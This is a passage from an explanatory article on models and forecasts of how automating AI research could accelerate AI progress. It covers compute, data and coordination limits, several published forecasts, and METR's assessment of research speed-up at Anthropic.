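where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Let T be 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing, because the company doesn't have enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. If compute then doubles, capability jumps to 40,000. A company whose compute had stopped growing could keep inventing better algorithms without getting a more capable AI researcher, and the feedback loop would break.

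Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this. The algorithms that AI companies have found may work best at a large scale because the companies expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

Gundlach and colleagues can't rule this out, since they tested techniques that had proved useful in large models. Their results don't show what researchers could have achieved in ten years of trying to improve small models. They also studied only the compute needed to train a model, not the compute needed to run it. In the extreme case, a dependence on scale would stop acceleration on a fixed set of chips. If compute keeps growing, or researchers change direction successfully, the dependence is more likely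 to delay acceleration than to stop it.

### Limits on data

Data could also hold back research done by AI. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, faster research on algorithms alone would achieve less than past trends imply. Gundlach and colleagues mention a study in which one carefully selected set of web text made training ten times as efficient, but most older datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

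Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of web text provides a one-time gain. Developers can more easily produce new data for the later stages of training, such as programming and mathematics exercises, and AI could help them. There is also evidence that better algorithms let models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious.

A lack of data would probably affect some abilities much more than others. A computer can check whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise improving programs over and over. It is harder to produce exercises in judging which line of research will matter in five years. In one of the models that Cunningham and colleagues consider, AI gets better and better at optimising algorithms while its broader abilities improve at an ordinary pace. A lack of data would then limit how fast the broader abilities could improve, but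 it would not stop AI research from accelerating unless the research came to depend on those abilities.

### Limits on working in parallel

Even with plenty of compute and data, a company may not be able to use all its AI researchers at once. The standard equation accounts for ordinary duplication of work through λ, but for any λ above zero, it implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible.

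Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods people or AI systems use to divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can put to use. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing until coordination improves. He thinks human research has rarely run into this limit because it has had too few researchers.

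Trammell shows why a company couldn't avoid the problem by using enough chips to try every possible model at once and keep the best. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. So researchers have to learn from some experiments before they can choose the next ones.

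Once AI does all the research, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

1. If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, it never becomes the limit, and progress accelerates under the same conditions as before.
2. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but progress won't keep accelerating.

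Suppose λ = 1 and β = 0.8, so that r = 1.25, and each doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers. If the limit is how many of them a company can use at once, the result depends on how that number grows, as the table shows.

| Growth in usable researchers per doubling of A | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13% shorter |
| 87% | 7% shorter |
| 74% | The same |
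| 50% | 16% longer |

An r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict acceleration. Acceleration is still impossible if r is below 1, because even with better coordination, total effort can't exceed what the available researchers supply.

AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people in some ways. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this could produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers a laboratory can use. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, though today's are much less diverse.

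Nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and comparing how much they achieve in a fixed period. The problem could be speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. They could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how much that group size changes. Fixing the period helps separate these problems from fishing out.

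METR has already tested an AI agent on NanoGPT, though it varied spending instead of the number of agents. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress roughly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent's results come from a single run and don't show whether the agent ran out of easy improvements or whether a well-coordinated team would have found more.

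Weak coordination could stop progress from accelerating indefinitely, but in the milder case it would only delay the acceleration. A small test like the one Trammell proposes would miss part of the problem, because experiments on the largest models take far longer than experiments on NanoGPT.

### The time each round takes

Some delays remain no matter how many researchers a company can coordinate. A training run consists of millions of small adjustments to a model, each of which depends on the ones before, so adding chips can speed up a run only to a limited extent.

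Ord calls the length of one round of improvement the generation time, and it ranges from seconds to decades. An AI system can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, while developing a better method of pretraining takes months, and inventing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. A system that keeps rewriting its own tools will probably run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same, so it needs the slower improvements too.

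Suppose a company needs three months of research and three months of training to produce each new model, and each model's algorithms are 50% better than the last model's. The company completes two rounds a year, so A grows 2.25-fold. If AI makes the research instant, the company completes four rounds a year and A grows about 5-fold. If the company also cuts training to one month, it completes twelve rounds and A grows about 130-fold. If training never takes less than a month and each round still brings a 50% improvement, A keeps growing at that rate but no faster.

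Ord thinks a sequence like this is quite plausible, with progress slowing only later, as AI approaches some limit on its abilities. A minimum generation time would therefore lower the peak rate of progress without preventing the acceleration before it. In principle, progress could keep accelerating even after generations reached their minimum length, if each one brought a larger percentage improvement than the last.

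Companies can shorten training runs, but this usually means using less compute. On the same chips, a one-month run uses a third of the compute of a three-month run, so the algorithms have to be three times as efficient to produce an equally good model. Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman, whose 2025 analysis Chan and colleagues cite, expect the longest runs to stop getting longer by around 2027, though this doesn't mean they will get shorter. Companies can also get gains sooner by improving a finished model instead of training a new one.

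Because so much depends on generation times, Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report them, especially for pretraining and the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. He also warns that a steady rate of progress isn't necessarily safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and progress never accelerated further, each year would still bring as much progress as human researchers would have made in ten.

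## How are these models used to forecast AI progress?

Forecasters who use the knowledge production function have to choose values for quantities that economists have measured badly or not at all, such as λ, β and the gap between today's software and the best possible. They choose different values, and they also ask different questions. Some predict when a milestone will be reached. Others calculate what would follow once AI takes over research, without predicting when that will happen.

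### Dating AI with the human brain

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023, also called the Full Takeoff Model, was the first detailed forecast of this kind. It predicts when companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Davidson started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra had estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, and how far better algorithms would reduce that amount. Her median date for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

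Davidson kept the brain as a yardstick and added research done by AI. His model divides research on AI software and chips into many tasks, then estimates how much effective compute AI needs to do 20% of them and how much to do them all. As AI takes over more tasks, research effort rises. The model uses the knowledge production function to calculate how much that effort improves software efficiency. More efficient software raises effective compute, which lets AI take over still more tasks.

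Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all tasks as to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, going from a fifth of tasks to all of them takes four years. If AI's help raises growth to 25-fold a year, it takes less than three.

With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same equations give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. Davidson's result depends most on how much effective compute AGI needs, and comparisons with the brain give only a rough estimate of that.

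### Centuries of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) calculate how much technological progress of every kind the world would make in the ten years after AI's research effort catches up with that of all human researchers.

They apply g = θ · E^λ / A^β to the whole economy, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. (Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 for β assumes that λ is 1.) If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year and becomes about 3.5 times as advanced over a century.

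To fit that century into a decade, technology has to improve ten times as fast. Effort would have to jump 10^(1/0.75) = 21.5-fold to reach this pace, then grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to maintain it. Including the initial jump, effort would increase 620-fold over the ten years.

Even MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario goes far beyond this. It assumes that companies can no longer train larger models, but that software efficiency still rises 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running AI doubles every year. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that technology would become about 50 times as advanced, which is more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. Solving their equation exactly with these numbers gives somewhat less, about 33-fold or 280 years.

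In the aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year. By the end of the decade, effort is ten million times greater than in the conservative scenario, but the same equation gives only about 380 more years of progress. With β at 2.4, new ideas get harder to find so quickly that even enormous differences in effort have a limited effect.

The forecast is much more sensitive to λ. If λ is 0.75, a ten-million-fold rise in effort makes discovery almost 180,000 times as fast, before accounting for fishing out. The historical evidence on λ comes from increases in effort of perhaps twentyfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that λ might be even higher for AI. They cite Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication effect in human research to less able recruits, a problem that copies of an AI system don't have.

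In a note that credits Trammell with the point, they also try a much less favourable equation:

g = θ · ln(E)

This equation has no fishing out, but each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. They set the starting point so that an extra 1% of effort initially helps as much as it does with λ = 0.75. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. If effort grows steadily over the ten years, growth averages about 10.5%, and the decade brings roughly 70 years of progress. Putting fishing out back in, with β = 2.4, cuts this to about 35 years. The same amount of AI labour could therefore bring almost three centuries of progress in the decade or less than half a century, depending on how well a vast number of researchers can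 work in parallel.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider research that needs laboratories, clinical trials or other physical work. They argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for a standstill in medicine. AI researchers could also reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the best experiments. The argument about averages is weaker than it looks, because A in their equation is the productivity of the whole economy, and a century of progress in mathematics would not by itself make houses or hospital care much cheaper.

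### How far software could go on the same chips

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how much AI would progress through better software alone once it has fully automated AI research. They think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

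Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill simulate the feedback loop between software and research many times, with different values for the initial speed-up, for r and for the distance to the limits of software. Their central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from data on efficiency, raised the estimate because better software also makes AI more capable, and lowered it for obstacles such as scarce compute for experiments.

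If λ is 0.6, at the bottom of that range each doubling of software efficiency takes 87% longer than the last, so progress slows quickly after the initial burst. At the central estimate, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and at the top, 26% less.

When r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until it approaches a limit, so the size of the explosion depends heavily on that limit. Davidson and Houlden estimated the limit by asking people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then having others review the answers. In a comment under the paper, one of the two researchers acknowledges that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulations allow, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. The 20% figure may therefore be too low, even if the estimate of r is right.

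### Research taste and the date of automated coding

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. Its current model predicts when AI will be able to replace a leading company's entire coding staff, a milestone called the automated coder, and how soon superintelligence would follow.

To date the automated coder, the project extrapolates METR's measurements of AI systems' time horizons on coding tasks. The extrapolation runs in effective compute instead of calendar years, so it slows down if companies run short of chips or money and speeds up if AI helps with research. Software efficiency follows a knowledge production function:

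g = θ · E / A^β

Here research effort, E, is the number of experiments a company can run multiplied by its "research taste", meaning how much it learns from each one. Taste includes choosing a direction, selecting experiments and interpreting the results. Automated coding helps a company set up more experiments, but the company still needs compute to run them. Once compute limits the number of experiments, research speeds up mainly because AI gets better at choosing them. AI first replaces the researchers whose judgement is poorest, so average taste rises slowly until AI has better judgement than most of the staff.

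Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last, while better taste makes each experiment two thirds more valuable. Research effort then rises more slowly than difficulty, so the next doubling takes 20% longer. With the project's median values, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would likewise take about 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

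Progress can still be very fast when taste alone isn't enough, because companies in the model can also add chips. With the values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

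In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, put his median for the automated coder in late 2029. Lifland put his in mid-2032, later than the model's median of late 2030, to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. He was very uncertain, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 2027 and 2085. By the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median to mid-2028 and Lifland had changed his by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which accompanied a revision of the model, reports that their dates have since become slightly earlier.

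The forecast date of the automated coder depends heavily on whether doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Suppose AI needs 16 more doublings and the next one takes six months. If every doubling takes six months, all 16 take eight years. If each takes 10% less time than the last, they take four years, and if each takes 10% more, they take 18. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the December model on this point. Changing this one parameter could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and METR's note argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

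The simpler model in METR's note predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. It doesn't model research taste and software engineering separately, so it leaves out the possibility that AI masters one long before the other. Its forecast is therefore less sensitive to guesses about taste, though it still relies on them.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

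AI could also improve the chips it runs on and help build more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate how strong these feedback loops would be. For chip design, they start with the estimate in Davidson's 2023 report that r is about 5 for the computing power a dollar buys. They reduce it to 3 because they assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research. They then double it to 6, because better chips let a company train more capable AI as well as run more copies. They lower this to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and lower it further, without giving a number, because experts say that current chip technology is approaching its physical limits. They still consider r comfortably above 1.

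Chip production also needs physical work. If robots can build chip factories and more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much, which gives an r of 1. Better robots would raise r, while scarce raw materials would lower it.

| What AI improves | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software | 50% |
| Chip design | 65% |
| Chip production | 80% |
| Software and chip design | 75% |
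| All of these | 90% |

These are rough guesses that don't account for regulation or anything else people might do to slow AI down. The combined chances are higher because the returns add up when the loops work together. The increase is limited because the loops could fail for the same reason. For example, all of them would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little help in research.

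*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this reasoning in a model where a discovery in one sector can make research in others more productive. Better technology also raises economic output, which pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

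Two sectors can sustain an acceleration together even if neither could alone. In a simplified example, returns to research are 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, and AI does all the research in both. The number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip power. If research effort rises by 10%, software eventually improves by 7% and chips by 5%, so companies can run about 12% more AI researchers. Progress accelerates because this increase is larger than the original 10%.

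An increase in AI effort can produce a larger one even if AI doesn't do all the research in both sectors. Suppose returns are 0.9 for software and 4 for chips, and AI does all the software research but only 5% of the chip research. A 10% rise in AI effort then adds about 0.5% to the effort going into chips. Software improves by 9% and chips by 2%, for a total of about 11%, which exceeds the initial 10%. If these improvements also made the economy 1% larger, and companies spent their share of the gain on chips, the total would rise to about 12%.

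Davidson, Halperin and colleagues fit a simulation to trends in AI progress and assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. This result depends on assuming that much automation, so it isn't a prediction that growth will explode in the early 2030s. Growth also can't literally become infinite, for the reasons in the section "What happens to the pace of progress when AI does the research?"

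The result also depends on AI continuing to take over tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. If AI continued to do only 5% of chip research and people couldn't speed up the other 95%, adding more AI labour would soon stop helping. The delay before an improvement can be used also matters. A company can install a better algorithm on the chips it already has, but a new chip design helps only after a factory has produced it in large numbers.

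### Why some economists don't expect an explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) put AI into the same kind of equation and conclude that explosive growth, which they define as growth in world output of 30% a year or more, is not imminent.

They begin with the opposite danger, that growth will fade as the human population stops growing. They cite Charles Jones's calculation that most of the recent 2% annual rise in American living standards came from gains that can't continue forever, such as better education and a rising share of people in research. Population growth of 1% a year would raise living standards by only 0.3% a year. If the population shrank by 1% a year, world economic growth would fall to zero within 85 to 250 years.

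Almeida and colleagues then compare three roles for AI:

- AI makes each researcher more productive. Growth can explode in this model, but only if the human population keeps growing, and it collapses if the population shrinks.
- AI increases the effective number of researchers. Growth can explode, collapse or settle at a constant rate, depending on how hard new ideas are to find.
- AI strengthens the standing-on-shoulders effect by making existing knowledge more useful. The economy can then settle into steady growth, with or without fishing out.

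Simulations based on American data suggest that AI may not be enough to speed up discovery indefinitely. Growth could briefly become explosive if AI produced ideas faster than its own long-run rate, but a lasting explosion would require an unlikely combination of parameter values.

This conclusion doesn't directly contradict Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, because Almeida and colleagues rule out AGI, which they describe as still in the realms of science fiction. If research still needs people, a stagnating population eventually limits growth, however good their tools are. The other forecasts assume AI can replace researchers. Economists who accept the same equation can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about what AI will be able to do.

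They could also disagree about φ, since published estimates vary enough to justify almost any forecast. Almeida and colleagues cite estimates of −2.1 from Bloom and colleagues, 0.98 from Ang and Madsen, and between 1.02 and 1.24 from Klüppel and Knott. If the last estimates are right, growth would accelerate even without AI. Klüppel and Knott agree that research productivity has fallen, but suspect that this is because companies and universities have become worse at organising research.

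Growth could also fall short because people can't afford what the machines make. Almeida and colleagues mention a model by Gries and Naudé in which automation increases inequality so much that demand weakens and growth stops. None of the five forecasts includes this possibility.

### Extending the trend line

The simplest forecasts extend a trend until it reaches a threshold, such as a time horizon of one month, without using a production function. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that if time horizons kept doubling every seven months, AI would automate many tasks that take human experts up to a month within three to six years.

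The result depends on which part of the trend the forecaster extends. In December 2025, Kokotajlo ran the model with steady exponential growth and his other settings unchanged, and the automated coder arrived in 2034. When he used the faster pace of recent years, a doubling about every four months, it arrived in 2030. He suspected the faster pace wouldn't last, because companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024 and couldn't keep doing so at that rate once it took up most of their training compute.

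The AI Futures Project also extrapolates revenue. In late 2025, leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and that figure was growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project admits there is something silly about this extrapolation, since growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off. It still gives the method some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

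Forecasters who extrapolate trends don't have to guess λ and β. They assume that whatever produced past progress will continue in the same proportions. This works well for a year or two, but it is less reliable once companies can't keep multiplying their spending on chips, which would slow the trend, or once AI does much of the research, which could speed it up. A production function can represent both changes, but the forecaster then needs values for the exponents λ and β.

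### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Question | Answer | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | When will AGI arrive? | 2040 originally, late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data | How much effective compute AGI needs |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | How much technology would a decade of AI research bring? | More than 300 years' worth | λ stays at 0.75 as effort rises ten-million-fold |
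| Davidson and Houlden | How much AI progress would fit into a year on the same chips? | More than 3 years' worth (60%), more than 10 (20%) | r and the distance to the limits of software |
| AI Futures Project | When will AI replace a company's coders? | About mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Whether time horizons get easier to double |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | When does automated research make growth explosive? | Within six years of full automation in software and 5% elsewhere | Automation keeps advancing |
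| Almeida and colleagues | Is a growth explosion imminent? | No | Research still needs people |
| Revenue trend | When will AI revenue equal most of the world economy? | Around the end of 2031 | Revenue keeps growing about fourfold a year |

The answers can't simply be averaged. A forecaster could, without contradiction, expect automated coding in 2028, an r below 1 and no growth explosion for decades. Another could expect automated coding much later, followed by an explosion within a year.

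### Which predictions can be checked already?

Very few of these forecasts can be tested yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse, Davidson and Houlden, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues all describe what would happen after AI takes over research, so until then people can test only the inputs to their models. Almeida and colleagues' conclusion that a growth explosion is not imminent has held so far, but few forecasters expected the world economy to be growing by 30% a year by now.

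Forecasts based on the brain are the oldest. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, which was wrong, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, and since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. The AI Futures Project considers this record surprisingly good compared with what most people at the time would have said. That may be so, but the forecasts that look good can't be checked until their dates arrive.

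None of the predictions from Davidson's 2023 model can be checked yet, but its inputs were too pessimistic. Surveys of experts are also hard to score, because experts can give very different dates for milestones that sound much alike. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

The model behind *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. With median settings, it predicted a "superhuman coder" in January 2027 if time horizons got easier to double, or in September 2028 if they didn't. (This is a stricter standard than an automated coder, because a superhuman coder has to match a company that could copy its best programmers 30 times over and run them 30 times as fast.) In December 2025, the project's new model moved the forecast for this milestone to December 2031.

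Only a small part of the five-year change came from new evidence. The project attributes about one year to new parameter values, including slower progress than expected on one measure of time horizons. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added another year, and the need for compute to run experiments added a third. The remaining two years came from correcting the old model's overestimate of how much AI would contribute to research before the milestone.

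Part of that overstatement came from a mistake about the knowledge production function. The old model inadvertently assumed that a given percentage improvement in software never gets harder, as in Romer's 1990 equation. The model also had a bug in how it estimated AI's contribution between the present and the milestone.

Lifland distrusted the old model and kept his median for the superhuman coder at 2030, about a year later than the model's December 2028. By late 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But within about three months of the new model's release, Kokotajlo had moved his date for the automated coder more than a year earlier.

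The scenario is harder to score than the model. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. They wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, but accepted that any one detailed story is unlikely to come true. A missed event in the scenario is therefore weaker evidence against the forecast than a missed date in the model. The model's first date, January 2027, is still to come.

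## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic already. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. But progress can speed up for a while and then level off. An acceleration sustains itself only if better AI adds enough research effort to keep progress speeding up even if a company stops adding people and chips.

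### A test with three numbers

Cunningham and colleagues proposed a test for this in September 2026. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. An acceleration sustains itself if

returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × gain in ECI from better algorithms > 1

They use 1 for the first number because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. The third number is about 6.5, so doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds just as much, which may not hold if some algorithms help only at large scale.

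The second number is the hardest to measure, so they calculate how large it would have to be to pass the test. Since 1 × 0.154 × 6.5 ≈ 1, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The gain over those 16 points would have had to be almost twelvefold to reach the threshold.

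Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work. If people account for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, making people four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

However, 9% is an average, and the latest points may have added more than the earlier ones. If half of the fourfold gain (a doubling) came from the last four points, each of those added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

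The calculation also leaves out a second feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI cheaper to run, so more AI systems can work as researchers. This loop could make AI progress accelerate even if the main loop is too weak to do so alone. The second loop seems weak so far, judging by METR's NanoGPT experiment, in which an AI agent soon stopped finding improvements.

### How much the answer depends on r

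The table shows how the threshold changes with the returns to research. A product above 1 in the last column means the acceleration sustains itself.

| Returns to research (r) | Extra effort needed per ECI point | Product if each point adds 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 13% | 0.68 |
| 1.9 | 8% | 1.07 |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. At 1.9, AI would already have passed the test, but using that value overstates the feedback, because Ho and Whitfill count only researchers as effort, while Cunningham and colleagues count people and compute together.

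Chan and colleagues point out that returns to labour alone should be lower than returns to all inputs. If people make up a third of effort and r is 1 for all inputs, r is about 0.33 for labour alone. Multiplying 0.33 by the 9% gain in people's productivity and by 6.5 gives about 0.19. Using an r of 1 and the 3% gain in total effort gives the same result. On these assumptions, AI is far from passing the test.

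### What companies and their staff report

Most direct measurements of AI's contribution come from the companies themselves. The table lists those that Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues cite.

| What was measured | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research work AI completes with only high-level supervision | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August |
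| Approved code written by AI | Anthropic | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Decisions about how to proceed in AI research | Anthropic, comparing Claude with its researchers | Claude did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models |
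| Share of research compute used by internal coding assistants | OpenAI | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |
| Productivity gain from AI | METR, by asking technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times |

These figures all show that AI is doing more of the work, but none measures how fast the resulting models improve. The self-reported gains are especially unreliable. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

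*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set itself a threshold for the overall pace of progress, which it will consider met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

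### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's data from August to October 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's small team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also estimates an overall speedup of about twofold, but with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 and only for well-specified tasks.

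Lorica reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic may therefore have sped up more than the rest of the industry. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR also included unreleased models.

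METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but says this figure is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and METR was told that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part.

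Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He also promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

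Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, describes the sceptical replies. Some critics objected that the redactions caused a lack of rigour. Others pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its capabilities. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer the second objection, because companies also buy compute for experiments and for running AI assistants.

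Another problem with the comparison, according to METR, is that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. This matters for Anthropic's threshold because the company promised to compare the current pace with the fastest earlier period. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

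### What a doubling would mean

Progress can double in speed without the acceleration being self-sustaining. Suppose the product in Cunningham and colleagues' test is 0.5. Every ECI point that comes from more people or chips then leads to another half point through better AI research, which leads to another quarter point, and so on, for a total of two points. If people and chips keep growing at the same rate as before, progress settles at twice its old pace, but it gradually fades if they stop growing.

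With a product of 0.56, as in their rough calculation, the pace would settle at about 2.3 times the old one. If the product were above 1, progress would keep accelerating, but it would also be twice as fast at some point. We therefore can't tell from METR's estimate which of these is happening. We would need to see whether progress keeps speeding up while the numbers of people and chips grow at a steady rate.

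Doubling overall progress also requires more than doubling research. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance speeds up only the research and doesn't directly give a company more chips or data. Suppose algorithms normally become 3 times as efficient each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold. If compute keeps growing at that rate, algorithms have to become about 40 times as efficient each year to double the combined rate of progress, measured on a log scale. That is 3.4 times their usual pace on the same scale. With λ = 0.75, research effort would have to increase about fivefold.

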